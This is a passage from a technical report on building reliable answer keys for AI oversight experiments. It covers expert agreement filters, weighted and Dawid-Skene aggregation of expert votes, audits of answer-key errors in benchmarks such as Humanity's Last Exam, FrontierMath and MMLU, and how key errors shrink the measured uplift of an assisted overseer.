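Filtering by agreement is also likely to remove contested questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the right answers to hard questions are often disputed, that several qualified people may have to deliberate before they can defend one, and that the relevant knowledge often can't be written down as explicit rules. An agreement filter discards these questions before anyone has deliberated. Some should be discarded because they have no single right answer, but others may have an answer that one expert could have demonstrated to the other in ten minutes. The filter can't distinguish the two kinds because it uses only the experts' choices, not their reasons.

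GPQA partly addresses this by making an exception for demonstrable mistakes. The exception keeps a sound question that a validator answered carelessly, but only if the researchers can identify the mistake. A validator who does not know an obscure fact, or who holds the opposing view in a dispute, may have no obvious mistake to admit.

### Expert accuracy on the questions that remain

If a filter keeps only questions that both validators answered correctly, the validators' accuracy on those questions is 100% by definition, even if they guessed every answer. Diamond's rule allows one of the two to have made a mistake, so its validators' accuracy is lower, but it is still inflated because their own answers helped choose the questions.

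Testing new experts on the filtered questions removes only part of the inflation. In the example with 100 easy and 100 hard questions, experts average 70% before filtering. New experts of the same ability would average 86% on the remaining questions, because those questions are easier. The validators score 14 points higher, at 100%, because their own answers determined which questions were kept. An assisted overseer who scored 80% on the filtered questions would seem to be 20 points below expert level if the validators were the standard, but only six points below the new experts.

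OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* says that the company recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions so that it could compare them with its o1 model. The experts scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. An experimenter who assumed that experts would score close to 100% would have concluded that o1 was still well below them.

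A new panel's score can also help show what kind of faults a filtered set contains. In the model behind the table, new experts would score 78% on the filtered set if experts matched invalid keys by luck, and 67% if those keys were easy to predict. OpenAI's result is closer to 67%, but this is weak evidence that Diamond has many predictable faults. The new experts may have known less about the subfields than the validators. Diamond also excludes questions that most of the non-experts could answer, which makes the remaining questions harder. Since the best models now match the key on about 95% of Diamond questions, most of the new experts' mismatches were probably their own mistakes.

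Researchers who can't recruit a new panel can at least avoid scoring experts against their own answers. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* scored each reader of eye images against the other two, using only images on which those two agreed about the disease in question. A reader's own verdict therefore didn't affect the standard for that reader. But this method still excluded images on which the other two readers disagreed, which were probably harder than average. The number of images also varied from reader to reader, so two readers' scores could differ partly because one had been tested on easier images.

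## Combining several experts into one label

An experimenter who keeps the questions on which experts disagree still needs an answer to score against. The cheapest method is to count the experts' votes. It costs more to pay another expert to decide, or to pay the experts to talk to each other or to the question's author.

### Majority and weighted votes

A majority vote counts every expert's answer equally. It works well if the experts are about equally good, are right more often than chance, and make their mistakes independently. If three such experts are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, their majority answer is right on 97%.

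When the experts are unequal, the majority can do worse than the best of them alone. Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. The majority is right in three situations:

- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324
- The strong expert and exactly one weak expert are right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432
- Only the two weak experts are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

These add up to 0.792, so the majority is right 79% of the time. The weak experts outvote the strong one on 18% of questions, and the strong expert is right on four-fifths of those.

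A weighted vote fixes this by giving an expert with accuracy p the weight ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the expert is right. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero. The strong expert's weight is 2.20 and each weak expert's is 0.41. The two weak experts together have only 0.81, so the label always follows the strong expert and is right 90% of the time. Six weak experts would all have to agree to overrule the strong one.

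A single accuracy score is too crude for a radiologist who never misses a fracture but often reports one that isn't there, because their "no fracture" deserves far more weight than their "fracture". *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) gives a general rule for combining experts' responses. For each possible answer, the experimenter takes the logarithm of how often that answer is true, then adds, for each expert, the logarithm of the probability that the expert would respond as they did if that answer were true. The label is the answer with the highest total.

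### Adjudication by a further expert

In adjudication, two experts answer first and a third decides when they differ. On yes-or-no questions, an adjudicator who sees only the question produces the same labels as a majority vote of all three, because a third vote matters only when the first two split. If the two weak experts answer first and the strong one adjudicates, the labels are again right 79% of the time. The strong expert answers only 48% of the questions, but never sees the 16% that both weak experts get wrong.

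Adjudicators can do better if they read the first two experts' reasons, since one expert may have noticed something the adjudicator would have missed. But adjudicators can still be wrong. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should treat the adjudicator's decision as one more expert's opinion, because a different adjudicator might have sided with the other expert. If a data set stores only the final label, its users can't see this uncertainty.

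### Discussion and separate questions

Experts can also discuss a question until they agree. This assumes that the better evidence will prevail, rather than the more senior or more stubborn person. The discussion can reveal that the experts were answering different questions.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used discussion to build a reference standard for tau2-bench, a test in which AI agents serve simulated customers and must follow a written company policy. Two annotators independently labelled 120 conversations from its airline and retail sections. They did not see which model had produced a conversation, the benchmark's own answer, or any automatic verdict. Im had them answer three separate questions instead of giving one overall verdict:

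| Question | Initial agreement | Kappa | Final labels (yes / no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.686 | 68 / 52 |
| Did it comply with the policy? | 65.0% | 0.317 | 83 / 37 |
| Did it change the customer's data only when it should have, and make any change that was needed? | 75.0% | 0.477 | 67 / 53 |

The answers can differ within one conversation. An agent that properly confirms a request and then changes the wrong item complies with the policy but fails on the other two questions.

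The annotators found policy compliance hardest to agree on, although both had the policy in front of them. As planned in advance, they met once to clarify the criterion. They decided to judge the state at the end of the conversation, so an agent that broke a rule and then corrected its mistake would count as compliant. When they labelled this question again independently, they agreed on 74.2% of conversations, but kappa fell to 0.306. Both now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Under the new criterion, the label also no longer recorded whether an agent had broken a rule along the way, which some experimenters would want to know.

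After this, 80 of the 360 labels were still in dispute. The annotators were allowed to leave disagreements unresolved, but they settled all 80 in a meeting, wrote down a justification for each, and kept a record of their original labels. The evidence may always have been sufficient, or one annotator may sometimes have deferred to the other. One annotator was Im, who had designed the study, and the other was a colleague from the same company.

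Im therefore repeated the main comparisons of automatic evaluators using only the labels that the annotators had agreed on independently. The conclusions held for the first and third questions. The order of the evaluators changed on policy compliance, so Im does not rank them on that question.

Letting a question's author reply to the reviewer takes more expert time than the other methods. The reviewer raises an objection, the author answers it, and the reviewer decides whether the objection stands. This can save a sound question that depends on a fact few specialists know, when a vote would probably reject it. But the reviewer has to be able to recognise a good reply, and an author with a prize at stake has a reason to defend a bad question. The choice of review rule can therefore affect how many errors an audit finds, as it did for *Humanity's Last Exam*.

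### The Dawid-Skene model

A weighted vote requires each expert's accuracy, which experimenters can measure on questions whose answers they know. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, describe a way of estimating it when nobody knows the answers. They developed it for errors in patient records. It works as follows:

1. Guess the label of every question, for example by majority vote.
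2. Treat the guesses as correct and draw up an error table for each expert, showing how often the expert gives each response when a particular answer is true. Estimate how common each answer is as well.
3. Use the error tables in a weighted vote to calculate how probable each answer to each question is.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing. A question with a 70% probability of "yes" now counts as 0.7 of a "yes" question and 0.3 of a "no" question.

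An experimenter can work out who is accurate from the experts' votes, because accuracy affects how often experts agree with each other. In the earlier example, the strong expert agrees with each weak expert on 58% of questions, but the weak experts agree with each other on only 52%. If two independent experts have accuracies p and r, their agreement rate minus their disagreement rate is (2p − 1)(2r − 1). That comes to 0.16 for the strong expert paired with either weak one, and 0.04 for the weak pair. Accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% produce these numbers, but so do 10%, 40% and 40%, so the experimenter also has to assume that the experts are right more often than not.

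The table shows the results for the example, assuming "yes" and "no" are equally common and there are enough questions for chance variation to be negligible.

| Round | Estimated accuracy, strong expert | Estimated accuracy, each weak expert | Estimated chance that the strong expert is right when both weak experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| 3 | 77% | 67% | 45% |
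| 6 | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The first round overestimates the weak experts' accuracy because their own votes helped choose the labels. By the sixth round, the labels match the strong expert's even when both weak experts disagree. The accuracy estimates take hundreds of rounds to get close to the true values. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", though *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of the resulting solution is hard to characterise in general.

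*BayesPath* (2026) compared an error table estimated in this way with the true one. An AI model labelled each tissue image several times, from different views. The researchers recovered the model's main mistakes, such as labelling heart tissue as muscle, without using the correct answers. They scaled the votes so that all the views of one slide together counted as a single vote, because repeated views of the same slide are not independent evidence.

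With only two experts, the votes don't contain enough information to determine which one is more accurate. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models that classified code comments, and used 400 human labels to set the starting values. An expert project like GPQA, with two validators per question, would need a similar set of labels from another source. It would also have to simplify the error tables. A full table for four options contains twelve error rates per expert, and the rate at which someone chooses B when the answer is C is meaningless if the options are in random order.

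### Experts who share a source

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that once the true answer is fixed, one expert's response gives no further information about another's. This assumption can easily fail when experts trained together or consulted the same reference book.

Suppose the two weak experts look everything up in the same unreliable handbook, so they always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time. They agree with the strong expert on 58% of questions. Their estimated accuracy is then 100% each, and the strong expert's is 58%. The labels match the handbook's answers, so they are right 60% of the time instead of 90%.

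Much less sharing can still mislead the experimenter. If the weak experts use the handbook on one question in eight and answer the rest independently, they agree with each other on 58% of questions. Every pair of experts now agrees at the same rate, so the estimated accuracy is 70% for all three.

Difficult questions can also make experts err together, even if they have never shared a source. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the Dawid-Skene model doesn't account for difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that does. GLAD sets the probability of a correct answer at 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the question is. This helps with questions that are hard for everyone, but GLAD would still treat two experts who learned the same misconception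 as independent. An experimenter therefore needs to know where the experts trained and what they consulted, which the votes don't record.

### When there may be no single right label

Every procedure described so far produces one label, even when experts are almost evenly split. Elangovan and colleagues propose keeping the split and reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

In a simple model, if 60% of experts would choose the majority answer to a question, another expert from the same population has a 60% chance of matching it. On 100 such questions, that expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on 80 or more. If 90% of experts would choose the majority answer, the chance is 99%. A low expert score can therefore come from divided opinion rather than a lack of expertise, and a weak AI model can look as good as a specialist.

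They tested this on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. Five radiologists had labelled each image independently, and the majority answer was the standard. Three other radiologists and four AI models were scored against it on nine findings. The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show the pattern most clearly:

| Radiologists who gave the majority answer | X-rays | Accuracy of the three other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
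|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% |

The model trails the radiologists by only five points on the contested images, but by 26 points on the unanimous ones, where the standard is most trustworthy. Contested images can also reverse a comparison between models. The older Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on the contested images but worse on the unanimous ones.

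Their most dramatic example, enlarged hearts, is less convincing. They compare F1 scores, which combine the share of reported cases that are real with the share of real cases that are reported. Overall, the radiologists scored 0.68 and Gemini 3 scored 0.66, but on the 162 unanimous images the scores were 0.70 and 0.35. Only about six of those images showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes could produce most of the gap. The gap in accuracy was seven points.

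Five votes also give only a rough measure of certainty. If 80% of all radiologists would give the same answer about an image, a panel of five will still be unanimous about a third of the time.

Experts can also disagree on questions that have a right answer, such as whether there is a pacemaker in a patient's chest. Elangovan and colleagues restrict their argument to subjective questions, where the majority in effect defines the answer, but reading a chest X-ray is at most partly subjective. If a model could read difficult images better than radiologists, its score on the images they disagree on would not show it. Reporting the groups separately at least keeps those images in the results, whereas an agreement filter would discard them.

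### When experts can only rule answers out

Specialists who can't choose the right answer may still be able to rule out an option from their own field, as a cardiologist might rule out a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such exclusions.

For each question, the experimenter picks one of the K options at random and asks the specialist responsible for that option whether it is correct. A "yes" provides an ordinary label. A "no" rules out the option, and because the experimenter picked at random, each of the K − 1 wrong options is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

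Let A be the model's accuracy and q the share of questions with an exclusion on which the model picks the excluded option. The model can pick it only when it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A. Whichever wrong option it chose, the chance that this was the excluded one is 1 ÷ (K − 1). Therefore:

q = (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1)q

If a model picks the excluded option on 30 of 300 four-option questions, q is 0.1 and its estimated accuracy is 70%.

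An exclusion carries less information than a full answer, so matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2) ÷ A times as many exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. For a model with 70% accuracy, that is about four times as many with four options and about twelve with ten.

The researchers tested the formula on existing question sets, using small OpenAI models. They drew 300 exclusions per run, or 120 for GPQA, and averaged three runs:

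| Question set | Options | Accuracy estimated from exclusions | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Accuracy on the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 77.0% | 12.5 | 78.0% |
| MedQA-USMLE | 4 | 92.7% | 1.5 | 92.7% |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.2% | 3.8 | 59.5% |
| MATH, answer only | 5 | 48.4% | 10.8 | 44.2% |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 5 | 80.4% | 2.8 | 83.9% |

The averages are close to the full-set scores, but single runs on MMLU-Pro varied so much that the close match there is partly luck. Combining 300 ordinary labels (120 for GPQA) with K − 1 times as many exclusions, and giving the more precise estimate more weight, reduced the average deviation from the full-set score to 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the ordinary labels alone.

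In these tests, the researchers generated the exclusions from the stored answers rather than having specialists make them, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how well real specialists would do.

The accuracy estimate depends heavily on random selection. Suppose a model is right on 70% of four-option questions and always picks the same tempting wrong option on the rest. If specialists chose which option to exclude and always excluded the tempting one, q would be 0.3 and the estimated accuracy would be 10%. If they always excluded an absurd option that the model never picks, the estimate would be 100%.

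Mistaken exclusions lower measured accuracy most when the model is good, because a good model usually picks the right answer and is marked wrong if the specialist has excluded it. If 5% of exclusions on four-option questions remove the right answer, a model with 90% accuracy appears to have 77%.

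## Audits of answer keys

Even labels that experts choose carefully can be wrong, and the errors go unnoticed unless someone checks. In an audit, reviewers check some or all of the questions in a finished collection for faults. Audits of several collections that researchers use to test AI models and overseers have reported error rates from about 6% to more than 40%. Rates for the same collection can differ by a factor of two, partly because auditors count different things as errors.

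### What can be wrong with a question

The simplest fault in an answer key is a wrong answer. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 2,500 public questions of Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified* and give several examples. One question describes a patient with a complete oculomotor palsy, a failure of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and asks where the damage is. The stored answer was the reticular formation, a network of cells running through the brainstem, so a correct answer would have been marked wrong. The correct answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

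Some questions have no right answer. A chemistry question in the same collection gave the wrong molecular masses for a complex of proteins and lipids, so the numbers contradicted each other. A careless solver might still guess the intended answer where a careful one would get stuck.

Other questions are ambiguous and have more than one defensible answer. Zhai and colleagues treat one such question, about speculative decoding, as having a wrong key. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose text that a target model accepts or rejects. The question asked what share of proposals the target would accept if the same model did both jobs. The stored answer was "less than 1", because a chip may use different routines for the two steps and round the numbers slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, as the theory predicts. An engineer who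 has seen the rate fall just short of 1 on real hardware could reasonably object, unless the question specifies that it means the theoretical rate.

Finally, an answer key can pair a correct answer with a wrong explanation. This doesn't affect scores that depend only on the answer, but it can mislead an experimenter who uses the explanation to judge whether an overseer rejected a solution for a good reason.

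Suppose a collection of 1,000 questions has 50 wrong keys, 40 ambiguous questions, 10 questions with no answer, and 200 right answers with bad explanations. An auditor could truthfully report an error rate of 5%, 10% or 30%, depending on which of these count as errors.

### Collecting questions that models fail

The best models had started to score over 90% on older collections such as MMLU, so the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organised *Humanity's Last Exam* to collect questions that models couldn't answer.

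Contributors submitted each question with its answer and a worked solution. Several leading models of the time tried to answer it before a person looked at it. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model answered correctly, since that might have been a lucky guess. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced questions that the models failed to answer.

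The prize pool was $500,000. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which many academics may have valued more than a $500 prize.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions. Each question got one to three reviews in the first round, and the organisers expected each review to take three to five minutes. They asked reviewers to check that the answer was a plausible response. Reviewers did not have to verify a question if they lacked the background or would have needed more than five minutes to solve it. In a second round, the organisers and the most thorough reviewers chose the best questions, using scores and comments from the first round.

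The scoring guide mainly rewarded difficulty, originality and clear wording. Reviewers could choose "unsure" if they doubted an answer, but they would have little reason to doubt a plausible wrong answer to a difficult question. Reviewers were also least likely to be able to solve, in five minutes, the questions that most needed checking.

The organisers acknowledge this limitation. After the release, they paid people to report serious errors and recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full. When a student disagreed with the key, the students, the organisers and the question's writer discussed the question until they agreed.

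### How the filter concentrates errors

A filter that keeps only questions that models fail also keeps most of the questions with wrong keys. If 5% of submitted keys are wrong and a model gets 80% of the correctly keyed questions right, about 21% of the remaining questions have wrong keys.

The general formula is:

share of survivors with a wrong key = e ÷ (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

Here e is the key error rate among submissions and a is the model's accuracy on sound questions. The formula assumes that the model never happens to give the wrong answer stored in the key. With 1,000 submissions and 50 wrong keys, it gives:

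| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Questions that survive | Survivors with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 80% | 240 | 21% |
| 90% | 145 | 34% |
| 95% | 98 | 51% |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real collection. They show that the same filter does more damage as models improve, because a better model removes more of the sound questions while the number of wrong keys stays at 50 in every row.

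Reviewers can undo this concentration of errors only if they catch most of them. In the 80% row, they would have to reject 40 of the 50 wrong keys and keep all 190 sound questions to bring the error rate back to 5%. Reviewers with five minutes per question are unlikely to do that.

About 19% of the logged attempts passed the filter. If each attempt had been a separate question and all the wrong answer keys had passed, an error rate of only 3% among submissions would have risen to about 16% among the questions that passed. The real process was more complicated, because contributors could change a question and try again.

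Retrying may make the problem worse. A contributor who revises a question until the models fail will stop when a revision makes the question harder, but also when it accidentally makes the stored answer wrong. The organisers encouraged some revision, suggesting that contributors change details such as the number of options when a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

### Why estimates for one exam differ

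FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It reported that about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to the published literature. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

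The organisers' own estimate for the whole public set is 15.4%. They first had expert reviewers examine a sample of 300 questions and let the original writers reply to objections. The reviewers noticed some recurring problems, such as open-ended questions and answers that depended on how a number was rounded. The organisers removed or revised other questions with similar problems, then had reviewers examine 300 new ones. The 15.4% comes from this second sample, and the sample's size gives it a margin of error of about four percentage points.

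Part of the gap between 29% and 15.4% comes from the choice of subjects. When the organisers reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, their rate rose to about 18%. It rose to 25% on the same subset when they tested a rule that let a single dissenting expert flag a question, which they regard as close to FutureHouse's rule. If they are right, most of the remaining gap comes from whether other reviewers and the question's writer had a chance to answer an objection.

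The error rate an audit reports can depend heavily on how many reviewers must object before a question is flagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, a true error rate of 10%, and three reviewers independently check every question. Each reviewer notices 60% of the wrong keys and mistakenly objects to 5% of the correct ones. If one objection is enough, they flag 94 wrong keys and 128 correct ones, and report an error rate of 22%. If two must object, they flag 65 wrong keys and about 7 correct ones, and report 7%.

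The organisers have good reasons for wanting several reviewers. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the stored answer. Some multiple-choice questions also ask only for the most plausible option, so a reviewer who objects that no option is strictly true has misunderstood the task. But a writer's reply can also lead reviewers to accept a bad question. The organisers accurately call their figure an "expert disagreement rate". It would equal the answer key's error rate only if every remaining objection were right and the reviewers had missed no errors.

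Questions based on a contributor's own laboratory work are especially hard to settle. If the contributor's answer conflicts with the literature, it may be a discovery or a mistake, and an outside reviewer often can't tell which. An experimenter who uses the question to score an overseer then relies on the contributor's word alone.

### What *HLE-Verified* accepted and changed

Zhai and colleagues accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Their procedure doesn't support the conclusion that only 27% of the questions were sound.

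In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately, and several AI models made eight attempts at the question. In-house experts then accepted the question only if they had positive evidence that it and its answer were sound; finding no fault was not enough. They preferred this strict rule because a faulty question distorts scores, whereas leaving out a sound one only makes the collection smaller.

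In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and AI models also proposed repairs. The in-house experts chose among these proposals or combined them. They had to correct each question without changing what it was meant to test. They limited this stage to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, and computer science, where they thought they could settle disputes reliably. A sound question in another field, such as medieval poetry, could therefore be labelled uncertain because nobody on the project could check it.

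Many revisions changed only the explanation. Among biology and medicine questions that had not passed the first stage, the reviewers judged 38.2% of the answers and 66.4% of the explanations invalid. In mathematics, the figures were 36.8% and 65.9%. Reviewers of engineering and humanities questions marked roughly 70% of the answers as uncertain and confirmed fewer than 30%.

Zhai and colleagues also tested AI models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. They don't say how many of these questions had a change to the question or answer, as opposed to the explanation, but the share can be estimated from the models' scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on the questions with such changes and 9.95 points on the whole set. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up 9.95 ÷ 38.0, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for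 four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

So the revisions could have affected the score on about a quarter of the questions. This is probably higher than the share of wrong keys, because some revisions only fixed the wording or notation of the question. In computer science, 94.6% of the faults in question statements were of this kind. Faults in the answers were more serious. In biology and medicine, 97.2% of them were incorrect answers rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted ones.

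The table sets out the figures for the exam side by side.

| Who checked | Questions | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answers incorrect or misleading according to the literature | 29% |
| Organisers | Sample of 300 from the whole exam | Disagreement after the writer's reply | 15.4% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement after several reviews and the writer's reply | about 18% |
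| Organisers | The same subset | At least one dissenting expert | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Whole exam | Any revision, including to the explanation | 46% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only questions | A revision to the question or answer (estimated from scores) | about 26% |

Based on these figures, between 15% and 25% of the exam's questions probably had a fault that could affect scoring. The rate was higher in biology and chemistry than across the whole exam. Later corrections may have lowered it.

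Correcting the questions changed the models' scores much more than their ranking. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2% on the whole set, and GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. The seven models stayed in the same order, except that two that had tied at 30.0% no longer did. The gap between first and third place shrank from 7.1 to 4.9 percentage points.

Some of the improvement may come from how Zhai and colleagues made the corrections. AI models helped find and repair the faults, so the new key may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. The researchers work for Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models, and a Qwen model is among those tested. It gained 8.2 points on the whole set, in line with the others.

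### FrontierMath and MMLU

Even expert review that takes much longer than five minutes can miss many errors. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Early spot checks by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the collection, suggested errors in about one problem in twenty.

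In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid but planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores. A month later it published version 2, which corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, leaving 338 of the original 350, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The update therefore addressed errors in 42% of the original problems, including 43% of those in the three easier tiers and 38% of those in Tier 4, the hardest.

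Most of these problems were repairable, and only 3% of the collection had to be removed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". A mathematician can have the right idea for a problem and still drop a factor of two in the final answer. A program compares a model's answer with the stored one, so this slip is enough for a correct solution to be marked wrong. If all the errors had affected the stored answers, a perfect mathematician could have scored as low as 58% on version 1.

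All models scored higher on version 2, but their rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, the leader when version 2 came out, scored 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4. An experimenter would have learned much the same from version 1 about which model was best, but would have been badly misled when looking for a task that models could not yet do.

The early spot checks probably missed most of the errors. If about 42% of problems were faulty from the start and reviewers found faults in 5%, they caught roughly one in eight of the faulty problems. This is only a rough comparison, because the early checks covered a smaller collection and may have used a different definition of an error. A reviewer could easily miss a slip in a long calculation by reading the solution and finding the argument convincing without redoing the arithmetic.

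In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) audited MMLU, a much easier collection of questions. They re-annotated 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects and published the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. The errors include wrong keys, but also unclear questions and questions with no correct option or more than one.

The errors are spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, which was about 15% of all the faults in the sample. An oversight experiment that drew many virology questions would have a far less reliable answer key than the overall error rate suggests. Bowman and colleagues, who used MMLU to test assisted overseers, would have had the same problem in any subject where errors were concentrated.

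MMLU's questions came from existing exams and study materials, so its lower error rate is consistent with the idea that filtering for model failures concentrates errors. It isn't strong evidence, though, because MMLU's questions are also easier, and people make fewer mistakes when writing and checking easy questions.

### Precision and recall

An auditor who can't check every question needs a method for choosing which ones to check, and precision and recall measure how well that method works. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty questions that the method flags. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, while low recall leaves errors in the key and can make it look more accurate than it is.

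The most direct method is to have experts solve the questions again without seeing the stored answers. If an expert's answer differs and the question's writer admits the mistake, the key was almost certainly wrong. Recall depends on whether the experts can solve the questions. A reviewer who gets stuck is likely to leave the key as it is, so the hardest questions get the weakest check. The method also takes a lot of specialists' time. At a modest five hours per problem, solving FrontierMath's original 350 problems once would take 1,750 hours.

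Searching the literature takes less work and works well for published facts. An auditor doesn't need to repeat an experiment if three papers report its result. But a search can turn up outdated papers that contradict a correct answer, and it reveals little about a new calculation or an unpublished observation. Precision and recall are therefore likely to be better for established biology than for original mathematics.

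Auditors can also flag questions on which AI models' answers differ from the key. The precision of this method, meaning the share of flagged questions whose keys are wrong, follows the same formula as the concentration of errors, because the filter that lets wrong keys into a collection also selects questions that models appear to fail. If 5% of keys are wrong, a model that answers 80% of sound questions correctly gives a precision of about 21%, and one that answers 95% correctly gives about 51%. Strong models are therefore much better at finding errors than the models used to screen contributors' questions.

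Requiring two models to agree on the same alternative answer can raise precision if they make different mistakes. The table gives another illustrative example, with 1,000 four-option questions, 50 wrong keys, and models that answer correctly 80% of the time. In the first two rows, each model's mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. In the last row, both models make the same mistakes, and when they answer a question with a wrong key incorrectly, they choose the keyed answer.

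| Rule for flagging a question | Wrong keys flagged | Sound questions flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model disagrees with the key | 47 | 190 | 20% | 93% |
| Two independent models agree on another answer | 32 | 13 | 72% | 65% |
| Two models with the same mistakes agree on another answer | 40 | 190 | 17% | 80% |

With independent models, the stricter rule cuts the number of questions reviewers must check from 237 to 45, but it misses 18 of the wrong keys. It barely helps when the models share their mistakes. Models trained on similar text probably fall somewhere between these cases. Zhai and colleagues therefore used disagreement only to choose which questions to recheck, and they didn't treat agreement between models as proof that a key was right.

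A model's stated confidence is a weaker clue. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question statements, the models' average confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, depending on the model. This is consistent with models being less sure about unclear questions, but the difference is too small to identify individual faults. Checking only low-confidence answers would also miss many wrong keys, because a model can be confident and right when the question is clear and only the key is wrong. To find those errors, an auditor should look for confident answers that don't match the key.

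Response statistics use the results of many models. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for questions that models with high overall scores tend to get wrong, much as Land and Bikel did with GPQA. They tested their method on nine collections. In the best result, experts confirmed that 84% of the flagged questions were flawed, and precision was lower elsewhere.

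These statistics require answers from many models of different ability, and they can flag a question that is unusual but not faulty. A trick question that strong models get wrong and weak models get right would show the same pattern as a wrong key. The statistics also miss errors in the key when strong models give the same wrong answer.

Auditors can usually measure precision, because they only have to check the questions they flagged. Recall is much harder to measure, since it depends on how many errors they missed. One solution is to plant errors in some correct keys and count how many the auditors find. However, planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, which at least one expert has already missed.

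Two independent audits of the same questions can also be used to estimate the total number of wrong keys. Suppose one team finds 60 wrong keys, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the errors that the first team found. If it also found half of all the errors, there are about 100 in total, and the two teams together have missed 20. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to notice the same easy errors, because their lists will overlap heavily even if many harder errors remain.

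## Scoring an assisted overseer against a fallible key

Wrong answers in a key make uplift look smaller than it is when the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to them. If the overseer tends to repeat the errors in the key, uplift can look larger than it is, and a worse overseer can outscore a better one.

### Independent mistakes

Suppose each question has K options, the key is wrong on a share e of the questions, and the overseer's true accuracy is a. The overseer matches the key when both are right, which happens with probability a(1 − e). The overseer also matches it when both are wrong in the same way. If each of the K − 1 wrong options is equally likely, that happens with probability (1 − a)e ÷ (K − 1). Measured accuracy, m, is the sum of the two:

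m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e ÷ (K − 1)

With four options and a key error rate of 15%, this simplifies to m = 0.8a + 0.05. An overseer who is right 60% of the time alone and 80% of the time with assistance would score 53% and 69%, so the experimenter would measure an uplift of 16 points instead of the true 20.

Every measured difference between overseers is the true difference multiplied by the same shrinking factor, 1 − eK ÷ (K − 1). The table shows the measured uplift when the true uplift is 20 points.

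| Key error rate | Two options | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.0 | 18.7 | 18.9 |
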